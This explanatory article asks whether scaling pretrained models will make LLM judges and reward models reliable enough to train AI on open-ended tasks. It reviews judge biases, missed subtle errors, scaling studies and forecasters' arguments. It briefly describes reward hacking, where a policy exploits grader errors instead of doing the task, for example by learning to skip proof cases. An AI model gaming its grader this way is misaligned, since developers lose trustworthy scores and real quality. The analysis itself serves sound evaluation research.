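# Will larger pretrained models fix the automated grading of open-ended tasks?

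## What are automated graders, and where do they fail today?

An automated grader is software that scores the output of an AI model. Developers use graders to compare models and to train them. A grader can be a short script that compares a number with an answer key, or a language model that reads an essay and marks it. Scripts work well for much of mathematics and programming, but essays, research plans and business strategies need a grader that can judge quality. Forecasters of AI progress disagree about how good such graders will become.

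### How a grader trains a model

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Cameron Wolfe explains in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* that the prediction error falls smoothly as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), data and computing power. "Pretraining scale" means the amount of all three. Pretraining is a form of imitation because the model learns to continue a text as its human author did.

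Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model, now called the policy, attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The most common published method for models that reason at length is group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

Suppose the prompt asks for a plan to test a new battery material. The policy writes four plans, and the grader scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The software computes an "advantage" for each plan, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes every token of the best-scoring plan somewhat more likely and every token of the worst-scoring plan somewhat less likely, while the two average plans contribute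 nothing. Training repeats this step over many prompts.

This calculation doesn't use the actual quality of the plans. If the grader had given 0.9 to a bad plan because of its confident tone, the update would have strengthened that plan just as much.

### Kinds of grader

The most dependable graders are programs. If a policy is asked to write a function that sorts dates, the grader runs the code on a set of test cases. For a competition math problem, a script compares the final answer with an answer key. Scores that come from a rule, a test suite or a formal proof checker are called verifiable rewards. They can still miss errors. As Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hard2Verify*, a model can reach the right final answer through wrong intermediate steps, which comparison with an answer key does not detect.

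A summary of a news article has no answer key. For tasks like this, developers have long used a reward model. Human raters pick the better of two summaries, and a model learns from these choices to score new ones. (A generative reward model outputs its judgment as text.) In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the result "a proxy objective of what looks good to humans", in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog. An answer that looks good to raters often solves the task, but not always.

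An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade in words, often after writing out some reasoning. To grade a legal analysis, a developer puts the question and the analysis into the judge's prompt and asks how good the analysis is, or supplies two analyses and asks which is better. Developers don't have to write a new program for each task.

Developers can also give the judge a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria to check one by one. For a patient's question about chest pain, the rubric might give five points for advising emergency care, three for asking about other symptoms and two for not recommending a drug dose. A reply that meets only the first and last criteria earns seven points of ten, or 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the verifiable reward as a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion of weight one that a program can check. The survey *From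 Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics as a way to bring reinforcement learning to tasks without a verifiable signal. A rubric narrows each question, but a language model still has to answer it, and some criteria, such as whether an argument is sound, remain hard to judge.

### Why cheap checking matters for forecasts

An open-ended task is one with many acceptable answers and no program that can decide whether a given answer is good. Such tasks are hard to grade for reasons beyond taste. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* (April 2025), Helen Toner distinguishes having a definite answer from being easy to verify, two properties that people often confuse. Ease of verification is the one that matters for training. Whether a certain reaction pathway will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but someone must run the experiment to find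 out. It is easy to check whether a poem satisfies a list of constraints, even though many different poems could satisfy them.

That cost matters because reinforcement learning needs so many attempts. If people must grade each one, the developer can train only as fast as it can hire graders, and harder tasks need specialist graders. With an automatic check, the main limit becomes computing power, which the large companies can buy. Toner, of Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, gives this as the main reason developers trained reasoning models so heavily on mathematics and code.

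She then asks where else, beyond mathematics and coding, developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and how far training in the auto-graded areas will spill over into other tasks. She thought rapid progress would continue only if the answer to at least one of these questions was favorable. She guessed that automatic grading would spread to some new domains, though only a small proportion of what people want from AI, and that spillover would then let developers cover much of the rest with small, hand-curated sets of tasks.

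LLM judges are the most general candidate answer to Toner's first question. A judge can evaluate nearly anything, as she notes, but its evaluations are not guaranteed to match what the developer cares about, and whether they do has to be tested for each type of task. The generation-verification gap, which is how much better a model is at recognising good answers than at producing them, gives some reason for hope. Toner illustrates the gap with her own case, calling herself a terrible designer who can still tell a professional logo from an amateur one.

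AI abilities were still uneven in October 2025, when Toner gave the talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. Her first reason for expecting them to stay uneven was that some tasks are easy to verify and others are hard. Her examples of hard ones included business strategy, whose results may take years to appear, and scheduling a child's summer camps, which doesn't take great intellect but has no obvious reward signal. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, calls this pattern "verification asymmetry" and lists research planning and strategic decisions among the tasks where progress has been limited. Scale AI has an interest in this diagnosis because it sells data and evaluations for such tasks, but the diagnosis is common.

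### What judges get wrong on fixed tests

Researchers usually test a judge by measuring its static accuracy, which is how often it is right on a fixed set of answers that were not produced by training against it. This figure can overstate how good the judge is, because some correct answers are expected by chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers with human preferences. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human choice 85% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa was only 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is calculated as κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). Here p_o is how often the judge's verdicts match the human ones, and p_e is how often they would match by luck alone.

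Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap, cannot explain all of it. With three equally common verdicts (A, B or tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The 85% figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, and the treatment of ties probably explains much of the rest of the gap. Either way, 85% overstates how well the judge reproduces human verdicts on the full set.

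Some errors are random and do limited harm in training because they tend to average out. Systematic errors are more worrying. The best-documented ones concern length, position, the judge's own output and subtle mistakes.

**Length.** Two recent measurements of whether judges favour longer answers appear to conflict. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) expanded each of 50 answers to nearly three times its length, in a way that should lead an unbiased judge to call a tie. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for the long version minus the share for the short one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12.

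Both studies include Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 as judges, so the choice of judges does not explain the discrepancy, but the difference in method may. In ordinary pairs of answers, length varies together with content, correctness and style, so the correlation between length and the judge's verdicts can be near zero even if the judge favors padding when all else is equal. Soumik's design tests padding more directly, but the study is small and was done by a single researcher. Norman and colleagues caution that their result covers one prompt template and does not show that the bias is gone.

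Many judges give a different verdict when the same two answers appear in the opposite order. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first-shown answer's win rate was from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small open model Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-5.4 at 0.083. They switched off the reasoning mode of models that have one, which may have made some judges look worse. Individual reversals can cancel out in this average. In the same study, the median judge reversed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and on 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct.

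A low score on one task also doesn't carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest departure of 0.041 on MT-Bench. But on a set of news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs where the order affected the same model's verdict, and in 794 of them the model chose whichever summary came second.

A judge's verdict is also less reliable when swapping the order of the answers reverses it. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that four judges' original-order verdicts on JudgeBench agreed with the reference label on 60–69% of the stable pairs, but on only 47–51% of the pairs that flipped, which is no better than chance. Developers can address this by running each comparison in both orders and counting a disagreement as a tie, which doubles the number of judge calls.

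Judges tend to favour answers written by themselves or by models of the same family. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for this bias in rubric grading, using criteria that a program could also check to establish which verdicts were wrong. When an answer failed a criterion, a judge could be over 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if the answer was its own. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the bias moved models' scores by up to 10 points. Using panels of judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

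Judges' preference for formatted text may be part of the same problem. Soumik gave judges pairs with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown such as headings and bullet points. On a subsample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, whereas four of the five judges chose it 73–97% of the time.

**Subtle errors.** Missing subtle errors is probably graders' most serious weakness on hard tasks, where their main job is to catch work that looks right but is wrong. Pandit and colleagues had mathematicians mark every step of 200 solutions that leading 2025 models had written to recent olympiad problems. They then had models, including those that wrote the solutions, mark the same steps. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong steps that a grader accepted as correct, was 21% for GPT-5, 56% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 86% for GPT-4.1.

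These figures can count one missed error several times, because the mathematicians marked a step as wrong if it rested on an earlier mistake. When whole solutions were counted instead of steps, GPT-5 accepted only 6% of the flawed ones, though it also rejected 14% of the correct ones. Stronger models have come out since these tests.

Automated graders can miss errors of omission. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model used as a grader, accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro presented an equation as general but proved it for only one input. It also accepted a proof by cases that left out a case. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest type of reasoning error for both people and models to detect. Unlike a contradiction, which is visible on the page, an omission can be noticed only by someone who knows what should be there. Research plans and designs often fail through omissions,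 such as a missing control group.

Automated graders still make mistakes when they are given a rubric. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined the errors three frontier models made when checking rubrics for research reports and coding work. The models sometimes accepted partial evidence as fully meeting a criterion, and sometimes demanded things that were not in the criterion. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16% for research reports and 21% for coding, so a second judge from another developer could catch many of the first one's mistakes.

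### From fixed tests to training

The answers in a fixed test stay the same, but during training they change as the policy learns. The grader then has to score kinds of answers that it was never trained or tested on, a change known as distribution shift. The policy may then start reward hacking, which is raising its score by exploiting the grader's errors instead of doing the task. Overoptimization is training past the point where real quality starts to fall even though the grader's score keeps rising. To detect it, researchers need a reference evaluator, a stronger or independent grader that they keep out of training and that papers often call "gold".

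People disagree about whether more pretraining will make graders good enough to train models on hard open-ended tasks. Those who doubt it argue that training pushes models towards outputs on which graders of any size fail.

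## Why might larger pretrained models make graders good enough?

An LLM judge is a pretrained model, so a developer who pretrains a larger model also gets a larger judge. Optimists expect such judges to become good enough to train models on hard open-ended work. No forecaster or researcher at an AI lab appears to have published the whole argument, so the five premises below are a reconstruction. They draw on remarks by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Vladimir Nesov, who comments on AI forecasts, and on papers and essays about training judges.

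1. Models acquire the knowledge that grading needs during pretraining.
2. Recognising a good answer is easier than writing one.
3. Grading skill therefore rises with pretraining scale.
4. Better grades train better policies.
5. Skill that models learn on checkable tasks carries over to the rest.

### What each premise claims

In much of the text that models learn from, people judge each other's work, as in referee reports, code reviews and corrections on forums. Suppose a model has to predict how a referee finishes the sentence "The main weakness of this battery experiment is the lack of". A small model might predict "a large sample", which is a common complaint. If the referee wrote "a control cell", predicting that requires knowledge of how battery experiments go wrong and the ability to notice that this one had no control cell. Graders need the same knowledge to catch omissions, which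 they now often miss. But people also write lenient reviews and mistaken corrections, and a model learns to predict those too. It may be able to find a flaw and still give the polite verdict that is typical of its training text.

If judging is also easier than writing (the generation-verification gap), a judge doesn't have to be much stronger than the policy it grades. Grading should then improve as models grow, but not necessarily on every kind of error. A judge could go from 80% to 90% accuracy by getting more easy cases right and still accept the most persuasive wrong answers.

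Better grades help the policy because GRPO learns only from differences between scores. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a task in which models had to reproduce an experiment that had 14 requirements. Almost every attempt failed on a pass-or-fail score until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met rose from GPT-3.5 onward. Suppose four attempts all fail. A pass-or-fail score gives each of them 0, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. If a grader can accurately count the requirements each attempt meets, and the counts are 3, 5, 5 and 7, the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, and the policy can learn from them.

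The essay concludes that the obstacle was the weak attempts, not the task, and suggests that some discussion of hard-to-verify tasks today also mistakenly blames the task. On this view, a larger pretrained model helps because it makes better attempts and is better at telling them apart. But the essay's example is an easy case, because someone could list 14 requirements for the experiment, whereas the decisive flaw in a business plan may be one that nobody thought to list.

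If skills carry over between tasks, developers may be able to improve a policy on open-ended tasks without grading its work on them. A policy that learns to check its work and backtrack on math problems may do the same when it writes a research plan, even if no grader ever scored its research plans. Judging skill could carry over too, so developers could train a judge on math answers, where a program can check its verdicts, and then use it on essays.

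How much training on checkable tasks improves a policy's research plans matters as much as whether it improves them at all. If the policy needs three times as much of this training to gain what direct training on research plans would have given it, a large company can pay for the extra computing, but if it needs a thousand times as much, the company needs a good grader of research plans.

Different experiments test different premises:

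| Premise | Evidence that tests it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models acquire grading knowledge in pretraining | Studies that separate the gains from pretraining from the gains from later training | Judges improve as fast when pretraining stays the same |
| Recognising is easier than writing | Experiments in which the policy and the grader grow together | The grader's advantage shrinks as both get stronger |
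| Grading skill rises with scale | Tests of judges of several sizes on the same fixed answers | Accuracy levels off, or larger judges still accept subtle errors |
| Better grades train better policies | Training runs with graders of several sizes, which a reference evaluator checks | The grader's score rises while real quality falls, whatever the grader's size |
| Skill carries over from checkable tasks | Results on frontier work that has no answer key | Gains stay within mathematics and code |

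### How good is good enough?

The same grader can be good enough for an easy task and useless for a hard one. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and a policy writes 10,000 answers, half of them right. The grader accepts 4,750 right answers and 250 wrong ones, so 95% of the accepted answers are right.

Now suppose the task is so hard that only 1% of the answers are right. The grader accepts 95 of the 100 right answers and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 95 of the 590 accepted answers, about 16%, are right. For 95% of accepted answers to be right again, the grader could accept only five wrong ones, a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, roughly a hundredth of the earlier rate.

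In general, let π be the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and f its false-positive rate. The share P of accepted answers that are right is

P = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Solving for f gives the highest false-positive rate that still reaches a chosen P:

f = t × π/(1 − π) × (1 − P)/P.

With t at 95%, the numbers come out as follows:

| Share of answers that are right | Share of accepted answers that are right, if f is 5% | f needed for 95% of accepted answers to be right |
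|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 10% | 68% | 0.56% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.005% |

The 5% in this example is close to the 6% of wrong whole olympiad solutions that GPT-5 accepted in the test by Pandit and colleagues. If a grader accepted 6% of wrong solutions and 86% of correct ones, about 93% of the solutions it accepted would be correct when half of all solutions were correct, but only about 13% when 1% were.

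Developers can make the target easier to reach by using a larger pretrained policy, which succeeds more often from the start. At a 10% success rate, the grader needs only a ninefold improvement. Developers can also accept an answer only if several graders agree. If three graders each accept 5% of wrong answers and their errors are fully independent, together they would accept only about 0.01% of wrong answers and still accept 86% of right ones. But real graders' errors are not independent, because a wrong answer subtle enough to fool one grader is more likely to fool another. And as policies improve, developers move to harder tasks, where the success rate is low again.

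Low precision alone doesn't ruin training if the errors are random, because right answers in the hard example still score 0.95 on average and wrong ones 0.05. Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose the 495 accepted wrong answers are all proofs that skip one case, and the grader passes every such proof. These proofs are then more likely to pass than correct ones, and the policy produces five of them for every correct proof that passes, so training would strengthen the habit of skipping the case.

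So a grader is good enough for a task if, at the policy's actual success rate, most of the answers it accepts are good, and if this stays true for as long as the developer trains against it. A reference evaluator has to confirm both. The 95% threshold is only an example, and a developer might accept less for advertising copy and demand more for drug design. For an essay or a plan, "right" has to mean roughly that an expert would accept it.

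### Three versions of the claim

People who expect larger models to fix grading could mean different things. The strongest version is that scale alone is enough. A developer would prompt the largest available model to grade, then train a policy against it for as long as seems useful. If this is true, forecasters can predict grader quality from the growth of computing power. None of the people or papers discussed here defends this version outright.

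A more modest version is that scale suffices once developers add ordinary judge training, meaning further training on examples where the correct verdict is known. Such examples can be easy to make. *tinker rl verification*, a personal project, took 2,000 real proofs from ProofWiki and used GPT-4.1 to insert subtle mistakes that left the proofs looking coherent. Developers can then train a judge on the proofs, with a verifiable reward for its verdicts. GPT-4.1 was weaker at mathematics than the other models in the project, but inserting a mistake into a proof is easier than finding one. However, the inserted mistakes may differ from those that a policy learns to make under training.

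The paper *J1* comes closest to this version. It describes the quality of evaluation as the bottleneck for AI progress and powerful LLM judges as a core solution. Its method converts every judging task, including tasks without a checkable answer, into one where a program can reward the judge for the correct verdict. Reinforcement learning then trains the judge to reason before it decides. The paper reports judges with 8, 32 and 70 billion parameters, and the 32-billion one beat OpenAI's o1-mini and o3 on judging benchmarks. These results are from fixed tests, so they don't show that a policy could train against the judge for long without exploiting it.

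A small trained judge may beat larger untrained ones, but size still matters. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen 3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, closed about half of the gap between it and Claude Opus on held-out examples. The trained model often matched Claude Sonnet, but Opus, with only a prompt, was still the better judge. Training and scale seem to be partial substitutes here, and a developer who owns the larger model can use both.

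Facebook Research's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* used judges to train a policy, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. Results improved with larger judges. The project's paper, *LM as RM*, reports large gains on math and physics problems that standard checking programs handle badly, with no loss on creative tasks. According to the paper, the method works only if the judge is larger than the policy and is trained on-policy, meaning on freshly sampled outputs rather than a fixed set of old ones. The size requirement makes the result harder to apply to forecasts about the most capable models, because a company has no larger model to grade its largest one.

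The most cautious version of the argument is that larger pretrained models make graders useful, but never safe to optimize against for long. In remarks that Willison quoted, Karpathy warned in 2024 that a policy quickly learns to game its reward model, though he was describing the reward models of the time and didn't say whether larger ones would last longer. If this version is right, a better grader lets a developer train for more steps before quality starts to fall. The developer then has to stop, collect new human judgments and repair the grader. AI would still improve at open-ended tasks, but the pace would depend partly on how fast people could do this work.

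The modest and cautious versions differ only in what happens late in a long training run, so a judge with excellent static accuracy is compatible with both. Benchmark scores for judges, which make up most of the published evidence, therefore can't settle the dispute on their own.

### Amodei's confidence and its basis

Dario Amodei, the most prominent optimist, reaches his conclusion mainly through carry-over. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), he gave a 90% chance that there will be a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining doubt to disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan, and the other half to tasks that nobody can easily verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He was "almost certain"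 that there was a reliable path to these as well, but he called them his one bit of fundamental uncertainty, even on long timescales.

Patel objected that if the models really generalized, it shouldn't matter so much whether a task could be verified, since people become good at both kinds. Amodei replied that he was almost sure because models were already showing "substantial generalization" from verifiable to unverifiable tasks. The failure he could imagine was partial, with models mastering every verifiable task and many, but not all, of the others.

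Amodei reasons by analogy with early pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow body of literary text, and it did not generalize well to other kinds of writing. Models began to generalize with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad scrape of the internet. Amodei recalled giving a model a list of house prices and floor areas and seeing it continue the pattern, a rough linear regression it had never been taught. He thinks reinforcement learning is following the same course, from math contests to code and now to many other tasks. Patel asked why companies would pay for tasks that train a model to use particular office software if it could learn such things on the fly. Amodei answered that Anthropic aims to gather enough variety for the model to generalize, not to cover every skill.

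The analogy is weaker for open-ended tasks than for checkable ones. In pretraining, the text itself contains the correct next word, so OpenAI could broaden the training by collecting more text. To broaden reinforcement learning to research plans or novels, a developer needs a grader that can score them, and whether one will exist is the point in dispute. Carry-over would avoid this problem, but Amodei gave no measurement of how much of it Anthropic has seen. He also runs Anthropic, which sells these models and raises money on their prospects.

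He also attributes progress to more than pretraining. Since 2017 he has held that a few inputs, including computing power, broad data and an objective that keeps working as training grows, matter far more than clever methods. He counts subjective rewards from human feedback among such objectives, which is the closest he comes to a claim about graders. He said that pretraining still brings gains and that reinforcement learning now shows the same kind of scaling, with scores rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time. His confidence therefore supports a forecast of progress on unverifiable tasks, but it doesn't show that larger pretrained graders will cause that progress.

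### Proofs as a test case

Nesov's argument starts from a result in July 2025, when an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which a program can't easily check, and three former medalists graded them. In the announcement, which Willison quoted, OpenAI attributed the result to advances in "general-purpose reinforcement learning" and to letting the model compute for longer at answer time, rather than to a narrow method built for the task.

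In a September 2025 comment on Ryan Greenblatt's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Nesov called the olympiad results a probable lower bound on what models can in principle do on "informally graded tasks". That bound was far above what anyone was then using in practice. He thought improvements in 2026 and 2027 might close the gap, and that they wouldn't need the larger computing systems of 2026. His comment supports optimism about informal grading but not the claim that scale alone suffices, because he thought the existing scale was already enough.

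The olympiad result is also limited evidence about graders. The medalists graded the final exam, and we can infer little from that about what scored the model's many attempts during training. Proofs are also unusually easy to judge for an informally graded task. Unlike with a business strategy, the whole argument is on the page, and experts nearly always agree in the end on whether it holds.

Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, considered whether OpenAI had made a large internal advance in verification. He accepted that this could help with aspects of programming that tests don't capture, such as writing clean and readable code. But he doubted that better checking of proofs would help much with long, autonomous software tasks, and guessed that the gain there would be less than three months of ordinary progress. He also noted that Google DeepMind had done about as well at the olympiad,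 probably without the same advance.

He doubts that skill at judging work in one field carries over to another. If he is right, developers will have to build and test graders field by field. Larger pretrained models might make each grader cheaper to build, but a company would still need experts in every field to check whether its grader could be trusted.

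## Do larger models grade more accurately?

If grading skill comes from pretraining, a large model should grade better than a small one after both receive the same judge training. Some studies have tested this by training several sizes of one model family on the same examples and measuring how accurately each grades the same fixed set of answers. Larger graders were clearly more accurate when the right verdict was a matter of fact, but the gains were small and sometimes absent when the labels recorded people's tastes.

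### Predicting which papers get cited

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained judges to predict which of two research papers had more citations. The judge reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates, reasons in writing and names one paper. A program can then check the choice against the citation counts and reward the judge if it is correct. The training data held 720,341 pairs of papers, each from the same field and period. Tong and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, in this way and tested them on 1,000 other pairs.

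A judge earned credit for a pair only if it chose the right paper in both orders. Random guessing would score about 25%, and a judge that always chose the first paper would score zero. The last column of the table comes from a different task, predicting which of two submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR had better review scores.

| Parameters | Citations, before judge training | Citations, after | Citations of 2025 papers, after | Review scores, after |
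|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 5.3% | 61.9% | 66.3% | 73.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.0% | 72.8% | 65.9% | 78.4% |
| 7 billion | 50.2% | 76.6% | 68.8% | 78.2% |
| 14 billion | 58.2% | 79.9% | 72.5% | 85.4% |
| 32 billion | 63.5% | 81.5% | 73.9% | 84.8% |

After training, accuracy on the main test rose with every increase in model size, but by less each time. Going from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters added 10.9 points, while going from 14 to 32 billion added 1.6. The sampling error on 1,000 pairs is about 2.5 points either way, so the last gain could be due to chance.

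The gap between model sizes was 58 points before training and 20 after. The smallest model's 5.3% before training is far below guessing, which means its choice mostly depended on the order of the papers. So part of large models' advantage as untrained judges is that they lack this bias, which training can remove from a small model.

On papers from 2025, published after the training period, the largest model scored only 7.6 points higher than the smallest. Larger models may retain more information about which older papers became famous, which wouldn't help with new ones. New papers have also had less time to collect citations, so their labels are noisier. But noise can't be the main reason for the low scores, because a judge built on the newer Qwen3-4B reached 80.9% on the same pairs.

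Greenblatt doubts that skill at judging one field carries over to another. Tong and colleagues provide a partial test, because they also trained a set of judges on computer science papers alone and tested them on all fields. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge scored 6.7 points lower than the same-sized judge trained on every field, but the 14- and 32-billion judges scored almost as well as theirs. That suggests larger models are better at applying what they learn in one field to others. However, a judge built on Qwen3-30B lost 6.3 points, so the pattern may hold only for Qwen2.5. The task was also the same in every field, and moving from citations to something like the soundness of a business plan would be a bigger jump.

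The Qwen3 judges' gains from training persisted when both papers came from the same researcher or covered closely matched topics, and the judges also predicted peer reviewers' scores, so they learned more than which topics are fashionable. But citations measure influence, which isn't the same as quality, and the judges read only titles and abstracts. An abstract rarely reveals a missing control group, so the study doesn't show that larger judges catch more of the subtle errors and omissions that graders now miss.

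### Forum votes and three kinds of test

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, looked for improvement on several kinds of test. They trained Qwen2.5 reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. In each pair, the label favoured the answer with more net user votes.

A reward model of this type gives each answer a score r. It predicts that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

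P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The training loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the answer people preferred. Wang and colleagues tracked this loss on test sets from other sources as the amount of training data grew.

**Adversarial tests** pair a good answer with a polished one that contains a factual error, misses the question or leaves something out. The loss fell steadily at all three sizes. This is encouraging, since subtle errors are probably graders' most serious weakness today. But the benchmark designers planted these flaws, and a policy in training may produce different ones.

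The six **objective tests** cover code, mathematics, factual knowledge and following instructions, and each has an answer key or a program that checks which answer is right. The 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't improve on any of them. The 7-billion model improved a little on two and got worse on some of the harder ones. Only the 72-billion model improved on all six.

**Subjective tests** record preferences. Wang and colleagues used ratings by trained annotators, labels mainly from GPT-4, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. More training data didn't lower the loss on these tests at any model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model differed from the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models, which didn't differ notably from each other.

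The subjective result matters most for essays and plans, and Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for it. One is style. As their reward models grew, the scores depended less on length and formatting, whereas some of the test labels favour long, heavily formatted answers. A grader that stops rewarding padding would then look worse on a test whose labels reward it. To check, they fitted a formula that adds a bonus for style to the difference in scores:

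R = α(r_A − r_B) + β · (difference in style),

where style means length and the number of lists, headings and bold passages. With this adjustment the 72-billion model did beat the 7-billion one on the human labels, though it remained slightly behind on the GPT-4 labels.

Style explains only part of the result. Adjusting for it made a large difference on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels but almost none on the trained annotators' ratings, where the loss had also stopped falling. Even after the adjustment, more training data didn't help. Wang and colleagues don't settle why, but they suspect that forum users' preferences conflict with the test labels in other ways.

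Their other explanation is that the labels are partly unpredictable, because people weigh usefulness, brevity and detail differently. This noise can make the loss on subjective tests rise even when a grader's rankings stay the same. Suppose 70% of people prefer A in every pair. A grader that gives A a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61. If it becomes more confident and gives A 95%, its loss rises to 0.93, but it still picks A every time, so its accuracy stays at 70%.

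Accuracy avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7- and 72-billion models on the same set of about 800,000 labelled comparisons and reported accuracy with the style adjustment:

| Test | Kind | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | Subjective | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| Helpfulness, mainly GPT-4 labels | Subjective | 79.3% | 80.9% |
| Broad factual knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Objective | 70.3% | 79.3% |
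| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Objective | 57.6% | 63.8% |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | Objective | 80.4% | 86.2% |
| Polished but wrong answers (OffsetBias) | Adversarial | 85.7% | 87.5% |

A tenfold increase in parameters raised scores by six to nine points on these objective tests and by about two on the subjective ones. Scores on polished wrong answers also rose by only about two points, less than the steady fall in loss suggested. Wang and colleagues conclude that progress in subjective areas depends more on better ways of collecting and modelling preferences than on more preference data.

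### What caps measured accuracy

A grader can't score 100% on a test with wrong labels. Suppose that a share e of the labels in a two-way choice are wrong at random, and that the grader's true accuracy is a. The test counts the grader as right when both it and the label are right, or when both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 20% of the labels are wrong, a perfect grader scores 80%. Wrong labels also make improvements look smaller. If e is the fraction of labels that are wrong, each point of true improvement adds only 1 − 2e points to the score, which is 0.6 here. A grader whose true accuracy rises from 80% to 90% would see its score rise only from 68% to 74%. The flat results on subjective tests could therefore hide some real progress.

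Much of the noise in labels for open-ended work comes from disagreement among the people who supply them. If two experts agree on 65% of pairs, and each independently picks the better answer with probability c, then c² + (1 − c)² = 0.65, so c ≈ 77%. A perfect grader would then agree with a single expert 77% of the time, and with the majority of three such experts 87% of the time. A developer can therefore raise this limit by paying for more labels per item, provided that one answer really is better. If the experts want different things, as two editors might from the same essay, more labels only show which preference is more common.

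*EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of decision tasks for European executives, treats human evaluation as the best way to assess open-ended work but acknowledges that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers. A small difference between automated graders on such a test might therefore reverse with another panel. Newer models also can't easily be added later, because the benchmark's designers lose access to the same experts.

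No one knows how close the best graders are to these ceilings. The 68.9% on Chatbot Arena votes could be near the limit, or a better grader could reach 80%. To find out, researchers would have to collect several independent votes on each pair. Without them, a plateau on a subjective test doesn't settle the dispute, because larger models may have stopped improving or the test may be unable to measure the improvement.

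Labels from another model limit measured accuracy in a different way. *JudgeLM* (2023) trained judges on 100,000 judgments written by GPT-4, which is also the main annotator of the helpfulness test in the table above. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that many evaluation pipelines still treat a judge's output as the truth. Suppose GPT-4 labels 85% of a test's pairs correctly. A perfect grader would score 85% on that test, while a grader that copied GPT-4, including its mistakes, would score 100%. A larger model could therefore lose points on the pairs it graded correctly and GPT-4 had mislabeled.

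### Judging a model that is as good as the judge

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that a judge weaker than the models it evaluates can reverse their ranking. This happens on yes-or-no questions when several new models each get right everything the judge gets right, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks each of those extra correct answers as a mistake, so the best model receives the lowest score.

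High agreement with experts doesn't rule out serious errors of this sort. If a judge agrees with the experts on a share r of answers, its estimate of a model's score can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two models is reliable only if their scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 85% agreement, the scores must differ by more than 30 percentage points, but those of leading models often differ by one or two.

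Developers can correct a judge with a small number of expert labels. Let the judge grade a large number N of answers, and let experts also grade a smaller number n. The estimate of the model's true score is then

(average judge score on the N answers) + (average of expert score minus judge score on the n answers).

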